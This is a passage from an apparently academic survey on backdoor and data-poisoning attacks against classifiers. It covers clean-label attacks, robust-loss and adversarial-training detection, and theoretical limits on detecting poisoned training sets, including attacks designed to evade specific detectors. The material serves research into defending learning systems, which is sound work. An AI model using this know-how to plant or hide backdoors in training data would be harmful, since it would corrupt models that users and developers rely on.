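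A larger training set doesn't solve this, because the learner can measure the training error more precisely but still doesn't know what it should have been. If the normal rate is exactly 2%, the injection raises the training error to 2.49%. That increase is about as large as the random variation between samples of 1,000 emails. With 10,000 emails it is about three and a half times as large as the variation, so a learner that knew the normal rate would have good evidence of corruption. If the learner knows only that the normal rate is between 1% and 3%, the attacker has to inject more than about 2% of the training set before the training error is certain to leave that range.

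When the model class has enough capacity to fit a backdoor, the backdoor can slightly lower the training error. If a model can fit all the injected emails without making more errors on the rest, the number of errors stays the same while the number of emails grows. The error rate might then fall from 2% to 1.99%.

### Models that can fit any labels

Leftover training error also requires a hypothesis class too limited to fit the training labels. If a class can label all n training inputs in every possible way, its lowest training error is zero for every set of labels, right or wrong. Large neural networks come close to this in practice.

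In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced each label in CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, with a random one with some probability, up to 100%. Standard networks fitted the corrupted training sets perfectly, with the same training settings as for the true labels. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on test images approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

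*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks were effectively choosing from a simple class, training error would be close to true error, so random labels would have to produce a high training error. In fact, they produce almost none. Regularisation, meaning techniques that hold a model back from fitting too closely, does not reliably restore the high training error that would reveal corruption. In most of the tests with regularisers, the networks still fitted the random data extremely well.

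*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then trained them further on new images. The earlier training sometimes helped with the new task and sometimes hurt, so the networks had learned something about the images themselves and had not only memorised the labels. The training error does not show whether a network has done this.

Fitting random labels does not, however, establish memorization capacity, which, as Manoj stresses, requires a model to behave correctly on clean data and also fit the attacker's chosen examples. A network trained on random labels does badly on clean test images, so testing on held-out data reveals the problem at once. The random-label experiments therefore do not prove that a backdoor fits in a given network, but they do show that zero training error is no evidence that the labels are right.

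### Injected examples with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, unlike the attacks discussed so far, the injected labels are all correct, so the true classifier fits the whole training set. If the problem is realizable, the lowest training error is therefore zero, even for a hypothesis class with zero capacity. A person who checks the labels one by one also finds nothing wrong.

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who wants the model to get one particular test input wrong, without using a trigger. The attacker knows the true classifier, the clean training set and the test input, and may add any number of correctly labelled training examples. The *attackable rate* is the probability that such an attacker can succeed on a random test input.

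The model still has to fit the m clean examples, so ERM keeps its usual guarantee on overall error, of order VC/m up to a logarithmic factor. The attacker can't make the model's average error high, but can still choose which inputs it gets wrong.

How much choice the attacker has depends on how ERM breaks ties. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, each model labels one interval positive and everything else negative, and the truth is that every input is negative. Blum and colleagues compare two learners, both of which follow ERM:

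- One returns the shortest interval that fits the data, or the empty interval if there are no positive examples. It always gets this problem right. For any true interval, its attackable rate is of order 1/m, up to a logarithmic factor.
- The other returns the longest interval that fits, which here is the widest gap between training points. To attack a test input, the attacker adds correctly labelled negative points to all the other gaps until the one around that input is the widest. If the inputs follow a continuous distribution, this works for practically any test input, so the attackable rate is 1.

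Both learners have zero training error throughout. An attack on an ERM learner can succeed only on inputs where the models that fit the clean data disagree. For simple thresholds, that region is small, so every ERM learner is fairly safe. For the intervals in this example, it covers almost all inputs, so how safe a learner is depends on its tie-breaking rule.

For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, changing the tie-breaking rule is not enough. Blum and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee a low attackable rate on every distribution, however many clean examples it has. In one version of the proof, the clean data are all positive points on a circle on a sphere. The attacker adds the same number of negative points from a second circle that touches the first at the test input. Because the two circles are mirror images, nothing in the training set indicates which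 one the clean data came from. The learner therefore gets the test input wrong half the time.

A margin makes the problem learnable, but the number of clean examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. This holds even for a single injected example if the learner is a support vector machine, which chooses the linear boundary with the widest margin. With 5,000 features, keeping the attackable rate to 1% takes more than 10¹⁶ clean examples for the worst-case distribution, though ordinary data may require far fewer. If the attacker can add at most t examples, the learner can split the data into blocks, train a model on each and take a majority vote. The number of examples it needs then grows only slightly faster than t.

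## Detection by minimising a stricter loss

ERM counts an email as correct even if its score is barely on the right side of zero, and it checks the model only on the training emails, not on altered copies. Backdoor attacks exploit both gaps. Under a stricter loss, a poisoned training set can sometimes leave an error that a clean one would not. Manoj and Blum prove this for two losses. One requires a linear filter to separate the data by a known margin. The other, the *robust loss*, applies to any model and requires it to withstand every trigger the attacker might use.

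### Requiring a margin

Suppose the learner knows γ, the widest margin that any linear filter can achieve on clean mail, but doesn't know which filter achieves it. An email x with score w·x lies |w·x|/‖w‖ from the boundary. The learner looks for a weight vector w of length at most 1/γ that gives every training email a score of at least 1 on the side of its label. These requirements keep every email at least γ from the boundary. Some filter meets them on clean mail, by the definition of γ.

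Manoj and Blum's Theorem 6 applies to attackers whose triggers move an email a distance of at most γ. If the training set contains enough clean and injected emails, no weight vector meets both requirements, so the learner's search fails, which reveals the corruption.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some w meets both requirements. The clean and injected emails are again two fair samples, so w scores nearly all new spam at −1 or lower and nearly all new triggered spam at 1 or higher. If exceptions are rare enough, at least one spam email scores −1 or lower without the trigger and 1 or higher with it, so adding the trigger raises its score by at least 2. But a change of length ℓ can raise a score by at most ℓ·‖w‖, so ‖w‖ is at least 2/ℓ. Since ℓ is at most γ, ‖w‖ is at least 2/γ, which contradicts the requirement because it is twice the length the learner allowed.

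The same argument rules out any trigger shorter than 2γ, so the theorem is a little stronger than stated. It requires on the order of (R²/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε² emails, where R is the length of the longest clean email and ε is the permitted failure rate. The number of features does not appear in this bound, even though spare features are what make linear filters vulnerable. However, the theorem doesn't usually cover the attack with a random trigger direction, because that trigger has length 1 and the proof applies to it only if the margin is more than 0.5.

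In the two-feature spam filter, the margin is 1, so the learner allows weight vectors of length at most 1. The clean emails require w₁ to be at least 1, which leaves only (1, 0). The injected emails require w₂ to exceed w₁ by at least 1. The shortest vector that meets both requirements is (1, 2), with length √5, or about 2.24. Preferring small weights didn't help ERM, but this learner is also given in advance the length that a clean set would have needed, which is only 1.

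The test is much less reliable against long triggers. If the attacker adds ℓ invisible characters instead of one, the shortest weights that fit the whole training set are (1, 2/ℓ).

| Length of the trigger | Shortest weights that fit | Their length | Underestimate of the margin that hides the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 55% |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 29% |
| 5 | (1, 0.4) | 1.08 | 7% |
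| 10 | (1, 0.2) | 1.02 | 2% |

With a trigger of length 10, a learner who estimates the margin as 0.98 instead of 1 allows weights of length 1.0204, and the backdoored filter passes. Measuring the margin on the training set doesn't help, because the set already contains the injected emails and a margin of 0.98 looks normal.

A long training trigger does have a drawback for the attacker, who may then need a long trigger at test time too. The weights (1, 0.2) pass a spam email only if it carries more than five invisible characters, so an attacker who can add only one at test time gains nothing. For the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight along the trigger's direction shrinks to zero at a rate of order (log r)/r. This protects road signs better than mailboxes, because an attacker can easily add more invisible characters to an email.

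### Robust loss

An email that lies at least γ from the boundary keeps its label under every shift shorter than γ. The margin requirement is therefore a way of asking the filter to be right on all slightly shifted copies of the training emails. Robust loss extends this to any family of triggers and any kind of model. It is the share of training examples that a model h gets wrong when the worst permitted trigger is applied to each:

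robust loss = (1/|S|) · Σ max over permitted triggers p of [h(p(x)) ≠ y].

The sum runs over the examples (x, y) in the training set S, and the bracket is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The family of triggers always includes one that leaves the input unchanged, so a model's robust loss is never lower than its training error.

Suppose the only permitted trigger in the two-feature example is one invisible character, which shifts an email by (0, 1). The classifier now has to give each training email its recorded label both with and without an extra invisible character.

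- The true filter, (1, 0), labels all the clean emails correctly in both forms but disagrees with the 50 injected labels. Its robust loss is 50/1,050, or 4.8%.
- The backdoored filter, (1, 2), has zero training error. But it passes all 500 clean spam emails once they carry the character, so its robust loss is 500/1,050, or 47.6%.

No filter has a robust loss below 4.8%. A clean spam email with the character added is identical to an injected email, but the two have opposite labels, so any filter must fail on either the 500 clean emails or the 50 injected ones. This contradiction does not arise in ERM because ERM never adds the character to clean spam.

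### The accept-or-reject algorithm

Manoj and Blum turn this into an algorithm. The learner chooses a tolerance ε and finds the model with the lowest robust loss on the training set. It keeps the model if that loss is at most 2ε and otherwise rejects the training set as corrupted. By their Theorem 14, the learner defeats the attacker either way with probability at least 1 − δ, given on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε² clean examples. V is the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which has one function per model, marking whether the model fails on an example under the worst trigger.

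If the learner rejects a training set, the set is corrupted. Permitted triggers never change the true label, so the true classifier is right on every altered copy of every clean example. It is wrong only on the injected examples, so its robust loss is exactly α. The minimum robust loss is therefore at most α, and a rejection means that α is more than 2ε.

If the learner accepts and at most half of the training set is injected, the model is safe. A total robust loss of 2ε then means a robust loss of at most 4ε on the clean part. Uniform convergence, applied this time to the robust loss, gives at most 5ε on new inputs. If half of all mail is spam, any permitted trigger works on at most 10ε of the spam. The argument holds however the attacker made the injected examples.

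With enough examples of both kinds, one can also predict when a rejection will happen. Suppose a filter lets the trigger work on a share q of spam. It then fails on about that share of the clean spam in the training set and on the remaining 1 − q of the injected emails. Whatever q is, the robust loss can't be much lower than the injected emails' share of the training set or the clean spam's share, whichever is smaller. As long as the injected emails are the smaller group, the minimum robust loss is approximately α, which ordinary training error does not reveal.

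In the two-feature example with a tolerance of 1%, the learner rejects any set whose minimum robust loss is above 2%:

| Injected emails | Poisoned share α | Lowest training error | Lowest robust loss | Decision | Filter with the lowest robust loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% | Accept | Ignores the trigger |
| 50 | 4.8% | 0 | 4.8% | Reject | Ignores the trigger |
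| 600 | 37.5% | 0 | 31.3% | Reject | Obeys the trigger |

With 10 injected emails, the learner accepts a corrupted training set. This does no harm, because the filter it keeps still blocks triggered spam, but the guarantee covers only that filter. If the learner concluded from this that the data were clean and ran ERM on the same 1,010 emails, the resulting filter would still contain the backdoor.

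The attacker could also add the invisible character to legitimate mail and keep the correct label. The true filter then has zero robust loss on the whole set, so the learner accepts the set and doesn't detect the attack. The backdoor still fails, because any filter with zero robust loss must block clean spam that carries the character.

Rejecting the training set does not identify which emails to remove. Manoj and Blum show that identifying those emails is nearly equivalent to learning a safe model from the corrupted set.

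### An experiment with handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tested this approach on neural networks trained on the MNIST digits, where the conditions of their theorem may not hold. The attacker chose a target digit and drew a small X in the top left corner of images of other digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner defended against every change within that limit, not only the X.

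Nobody knows how to minimise the robust loss of a neural network exactly, so the learner used *adversarial training*. For each training image, the procedure takes 40 small steps that each increase the network's error, which produces an altered image close to the worst one allowed. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. For comparison, Manoj and Blum trained the same network in the ordinary way. With 0 as the target digit, they found the following, where all figures are shares of images:

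| Poisoned share α | Ordinary: training error | Ordinary: robust loss | Ordinary: backdoor success | Adversarial: training error | Adversarial: robust loss | Adversarial: backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
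| 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The ordinary networks had a robust loss of 1.00 even without poisoning, because small changes to the pixels can make such a network misclassify practically every image. Measuring the robust loss after ordinary training therefore gives no information about corruption, so the learner has to minimise the robust loss during training to detect it.

With adversarial training, the robust loss rises roughly as the theory predicts. If the network got every injected image wrong and kept its clean loss of 0.09 on the rest, its loss on the four poisoned sets would be 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36. The ordinary training error of these networks follows α even more closely: it is about α + 0.02 in every row except the last, where it is slightly higher. The networks evidently learned almost none of the injected labels.

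With 5% of the training set poisoned, the robust loss is 0.13 instead of 0.09. Manoj and Blum estimated each figure from 5,000 random training images, so each could be off by about 0.02. When they repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the target, the robust loss was between 0.07 and 0.09 on clean sets and between 0.12 and 0.14 with 5% poisoning. But a learner who has only one training set and doesn't know the figure for a clean one can't tell whether a loss of 0.13 is due to poisoning or untidy handwriting.

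Clean test images would offer another clue. At the 5% share, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of the training images but only 3% of the test images. Models usually do better on the data they were trained on, so this gap suggests some training labels are wrong, though it would not show who made them wrong.

Adversarial training worked well as a defence here, whether or not the learner noticed the poisoning. With up to 20% poisoning, the trigger worked on at most 2% of images for any target digit, and the network's accuracy on clean images hardly changed. At 30%, the trigger worked on 3% to 6% of images, depending on the target. A learner who set the limit at 0.10 would accept the clean set and reject the one with 5% poisoning, although adversarial training on the poisoned set also produced a safe network.

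### What the learner has to compute

The guarantee of Theorem 14 depends on V being finite. A rich family of triggers can make the robust loss class complicated even when the class of models is simple, and Manoj and Blum cite a proof that some classes with finite VC dimension have infinite V. For linear classifiers with d features, V is at most d + 1 if the triggers are additive shifts from a closed convex set that is symmetric around zero, such as all shifts up to a given length.

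Even then, the method needs a lot of data. With 57 features, a tolerance of 1% and δ = 5%, (V + log(1/δ))/ε² is about 610,000 before any constant factor. This is a hundred times the figure for an ordinary zero-error guarantee, because the bound divides by ε² instead of ε. Bounds for models with some remaining error generally do this.

The learner also has to find the minimum. Manoj and Blum show that this can be done efficiently for linear classifiers with bounded symmetric shifts, but warn that it may be intractable elsewhere. Adversarial training approximates the minimum, and its two sources of error have opposite effects. If the search for the worst altered image is too weak, the measured robust loss is too low and the learner may accept a vulnerable model. If the weight updates stop improving the model before they reach the minimum, the loss stays too high and the learner may reject a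 clean set.

On harder images, the robust loss is large even when the training set is clean. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, used adversarial training on three image collections. The resulting networks had a robust loss on test images of 6.6% on MNIST, 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet. A learner who expects a robust loss of around 50%, give or take a few points, would struggle to notice that 5% of the training set is injected. Ordinary label noise causes the same difficulty, but here the noise comes from the limits of the networks. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST because a reasonably robust network exists for it.

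### Choosing the family of triggers

The learner also needs to know which triggers the attacker might use. Suppose the learner in the two-feature example expects changes of up to 0.5 in the wording score x₁ but doesn't think of invisible characters. The backdoored filter (1, 2) labels every email correctly under every expected change, so its robust loss is zero, while the true filter's is still 4.8%. The learner therefore accepts the training set and keeps a backdoored filter, just as it would with ERM.

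A family that is too wide causes the opposite problem. If the learner allows changes of up to 1 in x₁, legitimate mail at (1, 0) and spam at (−1, 0) can both move to (0, 0). Every filter then fails on at least half of a clean training set, so the learner rejects the set. In real data, too, some small changes ought to change the label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1, which can turn it into a 7.

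#### Adversarial training that makes backdoors stronger

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to backdoors. They added a small sticker to the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images, all taken from the target class, and left the correct labels in place. They then measured how often the sticker made the network choose the target label:

| Images | Sticker size in pixels | Success after ordinary training | Success after adversarial training |
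| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 21 × 21 | 3.9% | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the poisoned share to 1% made the contrast even sharper, with success rates of 15.2% and 88.9%.

These results seem to contradict Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiment, but the two attacks differ in important ways. This is a clean-label attack, so training doesn't push the network to reject the injected labels. Clean labels alone can't explain why the attack works, since a model with low robust loss ignores every permitted trigger however the attacker labels the examples. The sticker must therefore lie largely outside the family of changes that the networks trained against. On CIFAR-10, for example, that family allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, while a sticker can replace pixels completely.

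Another experiment by Weng and colleagues confirms this for MNIST. They used a certified training method, which can prove for individual images that no change within the limit alters the network's answer. The proofs covered 84.1% of test images, so a trigger within the limit could have worked on only about one image in six. The sticker worked on 92.4%, compared with 36.3% without the method.

So adversarial training still worked against the changes it was designed for, but it made the networks more sensitive to a different kind of change. Weng and colleagues explain this by looking at which pixels most influence each network's answers. Adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns, which small changes can destroy, and rely on conspicuous ones. A sticker that appears only on images of one class is a conspicuous and reliable clue. NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, suggested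 in its meta-review that the findings better support this narrower claim, about triggers that agree with the class label, than a general trade-off.

#### Matching the training to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the family of changes. They trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 0.5% of the images had a small checkerboard patch but kept their correct labels. One version of adversarial training changed each pixel's brightness within a limit, and another, *spatial* adversarial training, moved pixels around instead.

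The patch still worked every time with a brightness limit of 12 out of 255. It stopped working only at around 16, where accuracy on clean images had fallen to about 70%. Up to 12, success tended to rise with the limit, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments. Spatial training reduced the patch's success to 3%, probably because moving the pixels distorts the patch, and clean accuracy was 84%.

The result reversed for a trigger that faintly blends a cartoon picture into the whole image. Training with a brightness limit of just 4 reduced the trigger's success rate from 98% to under 5%, while spatial training left it at about 80%.

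At about the same clean accuracy, the patch still worked on 45% of images after training with random distortions, compared with 3% after spatial adversarial training, which uses the worst-case distortions. This supports defining robust loss as a maximum over permitted triggers, since a low average would be easier to achieve.

Because a defender rarely knows the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced average backdoor success from 97% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, average success fell to 5.5% and clean accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, though one blended trigger still worked on 23% of images. Few owners of a working classifier would accept that loss of accuracy when they don't know whether an attack has happened.

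Gao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is limited evidence that adversarial training resists such attacks, because the same attack succeeded at most 49% of the time against ordinary training. They suspect that the attack's optimisation problem was too difficult.

#### Triggers that are hard to list

Some triggers don't fit into any family of small changes. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that certified robustness doesn't protect against physical triggers, semantic triggers (which are part of the content, not a mark added to it), or attackers who measure small changes differently from the defender. For example, completely changing one pixel is a small change when measured by the number of pixels altered, but a large one when measured by the biggest change to any pixel.

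Excluding triggers because they look too weak to matter is also risky. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger must be to reach a given success rate as the poisoned share α shrinks. They compared a linear model with a single neuron that can also respond to the square of one learned feature. Both models minimise the squared loss on data from two overlapping Gaussian clusters.

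For the linear model, the required trigger strength r grows in proportion to 1/α^(1/2), so an attacker who injects a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. For the neuron, r grows in proportion to 1/α^(1/4), so the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The linear model responds only to the shift in the average of the poisoned examples, and the effect on its output depends on αr². The neuron can learn the trigger direction as a feature and square it, so the effect depends on αr⁴ instead. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by order α², so measuring it would barely help detect the attack.

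In Seddik and Seddik's experiments on three image datasets, networks that learned their own features could also be backdoored with weaker triggers than networks with frozen features, at every poisoning rate tested. A defender who used a linear model to decide which triggers to guard against would therefore miss some that work on real networks.

#### Later evidence

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five other studies that found the same tension between the two kinds of robustness. According to its summary, they generally found that making a model robust to certain adversarial attacks may make it more vulnerable to backdoors. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) is more favourable to adversarial training, but only against certain patch and transformation triggers and only when the training accounts for spatial changes. *AI Security in the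 Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that covers many methods besides adversarial training, reports that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against correctly labelled or otherwise inconspicuous poison.

Choosing the right general kind of change may not be enough either. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested adversarial training against Grond, a backdoor attack whose trigger is itself a small adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the training made three network designs much more robust to ordinary adversarial changes but did not reduce the backdoor's success. Theorem 14 doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee requires a low robust loss, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 typically leaves a high one.

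Most of these experiments measured whether the backdoor still worked after adversarial training, not whether the learner could have detected it from the remaining training loss. Manoj and Blum's experiment on digits is still the main direct test of adversarial training as a detector, and they left open how well it would detect backdoors in deep learning more generally.

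## What a statistical test of the training set can decide

A learner who suspects corruption can use tests other than a loss function, such as counting words, comparing emails with one another or training a thousand models on different parts of the training set. But every such test fails if the attack produces the same examples, with the same probabilities, as some clean source would. Whether an attack can do this depends on what the learner already knows about clean data.

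### Two true filters, one training set

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li considered an attacker who can replace each training example, with probability α, by any example. They proved that for practically every hypothesis class, once α reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε on every clean distribution, however much data or computing time it has. For example, if the attacker controls 0.99% of the training set, no learner can guarantee a spam filter with an error below 1%.

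Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version of the proof that needs only two inputs. Suppose that 99% of clean emails are identical meeting invitations and 1% are identical refund offers. Two candidate filters both pass the invitation, but one passes the refund offer and the other blocks it. The learner has to find out which filter is the true one, because the wrong choice gives an error of 1%. Whenever the attacker gets a chance to replace an email, they put in a refund offer with the wrong label. With 10,100 training emails and α = 1/101, the expected numbers are:

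| Training emails | If the true filter passes refund offers | If the true filter blocks refund offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation, "not spam" | 9,900 clean | 9,900 clean |
| Refund offer, "not spam" | 100 clean | 100 injected |
| Refund offer, "spam" | 100 injected | 100 clean |

The learner receives labelled emails from the same distribution in either case. If α is larger, the attacker can keep the balance by using the extra chances to insert honest emails.

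The learner can easily detect the corruption here, because in a realizable problem the same email never has two different labels. It can narrow the injected emails down to the 200 refund offers, but it can't determine which 100 they are or how the true filter labels refund offers.

To do this, the attacker needs to control a share of the training set about as large as the error they cause. Kearns and Li also show that any model whose training error is close to the lowest possible has an error below ε on clean data, provided that α is below ε/4 and the training set is large enough. ERM therefore stays accurate on clean data when a small share of the training examples is malicious. This guarantee doesn't protect against backdoors, which cause no errors on clean data.

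The injected examples are so harmful because the attacker chooses them. If labels instead flip at random with probability η below 1/2, a model with true error R disagrees with the noisy labels with probability η + (1 − 2η)R, as Diochnos explains. With 40% of labels flipped, a perfect filter disagrees with 40% of them and a filter with a true error of 10% disagrees with 42%. The better filter still has the lower error on the noisy labels, so ERM finds it if there is enough data.

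A backdoor attacker can hide the attack by making the training set fit a second possible true filter. In the two-feature example, the true filter was (1, 0) and the attacker had injected 50 emails with an invisible character and the label "not spam". Suppose instead that the true filter is (1, 2), nobody has attacked, and the 50 emails are newsletters that sound like spam and come from software that adds an invisible character. The training set is exactly the same, so a learner who considers both explanations possible can't distinguish them by any test of these 1,050 emails.

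Manoj and Blum's robust-loss learner could reject this training set only under the assumption that an invisible character never changes an email's true label. That assumption rules out (1, 2) as the true filter, and therefore rules out the possibility that the training set is uncorrupted.

### Triggers and rare features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a similar argument about photographs, whose distribution nobody knows how to write down. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A network trained on these images was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in photographs do occasionally wear hats, so a training set with a few more of them is plausible.

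In another example, Khaddaj and colleagues left the training set unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. They also cite an earlier finding that adding deer antlers to images of other animals and objects makes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify them as deer.

The hats are corruption because an attacker pasted them in. The tennis balls are not corruption, but an attacker can exploit them at test time in the same way. A test that measures only how strongly a pattern affects the model therefore gives no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must rest on some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Their detection method relies on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training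 set.

This argument relies on examples and does not prove that nobody could find the hats. Some of the pasted hats look artificial, though Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that more careful editing or an image generator could make them more convincing. Someone who knows how often cats wear hats in ordinary photographs might also notice that this training set has too many cats in hats, so the argument applies to a learner without that knowledge.

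### Four detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give the detector that knowledge and ask whether it is enough. A fair coin decides whether a training set of N examples is clean or poisoned. If it is poisoned, each example is injected with probability α. The detector has to say how the coin fell, and it is wrong half the time if it guesses blindly. Pichler and colleagues compare four detectors:

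| What the detector has | Who might be in this position |
| --- | --- |
| The trained model and some clean examples | A company that downloads a finished spam filter |
| The training set and some clean examples | A company that trains its own filter |
| The training set and the exact clean distribution | Someone who knows how common every possible email is in clean mail |
| The training set, the clean distribution and the attack distribution | Someone who also knows how the attacker produces the injected emails |

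A detector in any row can do everything the one above it can, because it can train the model itself, draw its own examples from the clean distribution, or ignore its information about the attack. So a task that is impossible in one row is impossible in all the rows above.

#### A detector that knows the attack

How well the detector in the last row can do depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the distributions of clean and injected examples. Any set of possible examples, such as all emails that contain an exclamation mark, has a probability under each distribution. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

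Pichler and colleagues prove that

error ≥ 1/2 − (αN/2) · TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of injected and clean examples. If a fraction α of the training examples is injected, the distance between the training distribution and the clean one is α·TV. For a training set of N examples, the distance is at most N times as large, or αN·TV. The best possible test picks whichever explanation, clean or corrupted, makes the training set more probable, and its error is 1/2 minus half the distance between clean and corrupted training sets.

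Since αN is the expected number of injected examples, the bound limits detection only when an attack injects very few examples or very ordinary ones. If 50 injected emails are expected and the total variation distance is 0.01, even this detector is wrong at least 25% of the time. Its error can fall to 5% only if the distance is at least 0.018.

This detector works well when the trigger is conspicuous. If clean emails never contain the invisible character, TV is 1, and the detector can flag any training set that contains the character. It then makes a mistake only when a poisoned set, by chance, contains no injected emails. If five such emails are expected, its overall error is about 0.3%.

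#### A detector that does not know the attack

The detector in the third row is given the exact clean distribution but must work against any attack with TV of at least 1 − β. If β = 0.5, the distribution of injected examples must be at a TV distance of at least 0.5 from the clean distribution. This excludes attacks that are hard to detect only because the injected data is nearly ordinary.

The detector can still do little better than random guessing. If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is greater than 0, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and a permitted attack that bring its error arbitrarily close to one half. Collecting more clean examples can't fix this, because the detector is already given their distribution.

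The proof works like the birthday problem. Suppose there are K possible examples, all equally common in clean data. The attacker secretly draws a list of βK of them at random and takes every injected example from that list. The list covers at most a share β of all possible examples, so the injected distribution is at least 1 − β away from the clean one, as required. But the attacker drew each entry on the list from the clean distribution, so a detector without access to the list can't tell an injected example from a clean one until an entry repeats.

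In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Repeats from a list likewise become likely once the number of draws is around the square root of the list's length. The list grows without limit as K does, so when K is large enough, a training set of any fixed size will almost certainly contain no repeats from it. Because the attacker picks the list at random, they don't need to know which detector will be used.

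#### Black-and-white images

If K is finite, a detector with error at most e needs a training set of size

N ≥ ln(2e)/2 + √( (ln(2e))²/4 + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2e)) ).

For large K this is close to √(βK · ln(1/(2e))), the square root from the birthday problem.

An image the size of an MNIST digit has 28 by 28, or 784, pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are K = 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. For an error e of 5%, ln(1/(2e)) is ln 10, or about 2.3. With β = 0.5, the detector needs at least √(0.5 × 10²³⁶ × 2.3), or about 10¹¹⁸, examples, while MNIST has 60,000 training images.

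This bound would hold even if the attacker had injected the entire training set. With a smaller share, fewer of the N examples come from the list, so the detector needs more examples to find a repeat, roughly 200 times as many at α = 0.5%.

Pichler and colleagues evaluate the bound for several public datasets with an error of 10% and β = 0.001, which permits only attacks that differ from clean data almost completely. With their counts of the possible examples, the formula gives:

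| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 60 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.51 | 230,000 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.86 | 3.4 billion |
| MNIST in black and white | 10^236 | 10^116 |

Iris contains 150 flowers, so the bound does not rule out detection there. Adult has about 49,000 records, far fewer than the 3.4 billion required for detection.

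#### When there are few possible examples

Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result. The detector counts how often each possible example occurs in the training set and measures the total variation distance between these frequencies and the clean distribution. If the distance is at least α(1 − β)/2, it raises the alarm. This keeps the error at or below e whenever

N > K² · ln(2K/e) / (2α²(1 − β)²).

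Suppose a mail provider records only three yes-or-no facts about each email: whether the wording resembles spam, whether it contains an invisible character, and whether the label is "spam". Then K is 8. With β = 0.5 and an error of 5%, about 300,000 emails are enough if 5% are injected, and about 30 million if 0.5% are.

Detection is impossible if N is below roughly √K, and the counting detector is guaranteed to work only if N is above roughly K²/α². Neither theorem establishes whether a detector exists for the large range of N in between.

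### How far the impossibility reaches

The impossibility theorem concerns the worst combination of data and attacker. In its proof, all black-and-white images are equally common, so the clean data look like television static. The injected images are also static, taken from a secret list. They share no trigger, and a model trained on them would learn nothing useful to the attacker. The theorem requires the injected distribution to differ from the clean one, but it doesn't require the backdoor to work.

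Real handwritten digits make up a tiny fraction of the 10²³⁶ possible images, and an effective attack usually has some pattern that a model can learn. Both facts can help a detector. The result of Pichler and colleagues rules out a detector that works for all data and all attacks, but they stress that it does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and that successful methods exist.

They also construct an attack that does change the model's behaviour, but it is designed against one particular kind of detector. The clean data form two clouds in the plane, one per label. The detector reduces each example to a single number, its position along a fixed direction after adjusting for the label, and tests whether these numbers follow the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can flip an example's label and shift the example so that its number still follows that distribution.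 Replacing half of 150 examples this way moved the learned boundary, but the test did not detect the corruption (p = 0.24). A detector that used a different direction might have detected it, but an attacker who knew that direction could have adapted the attack.

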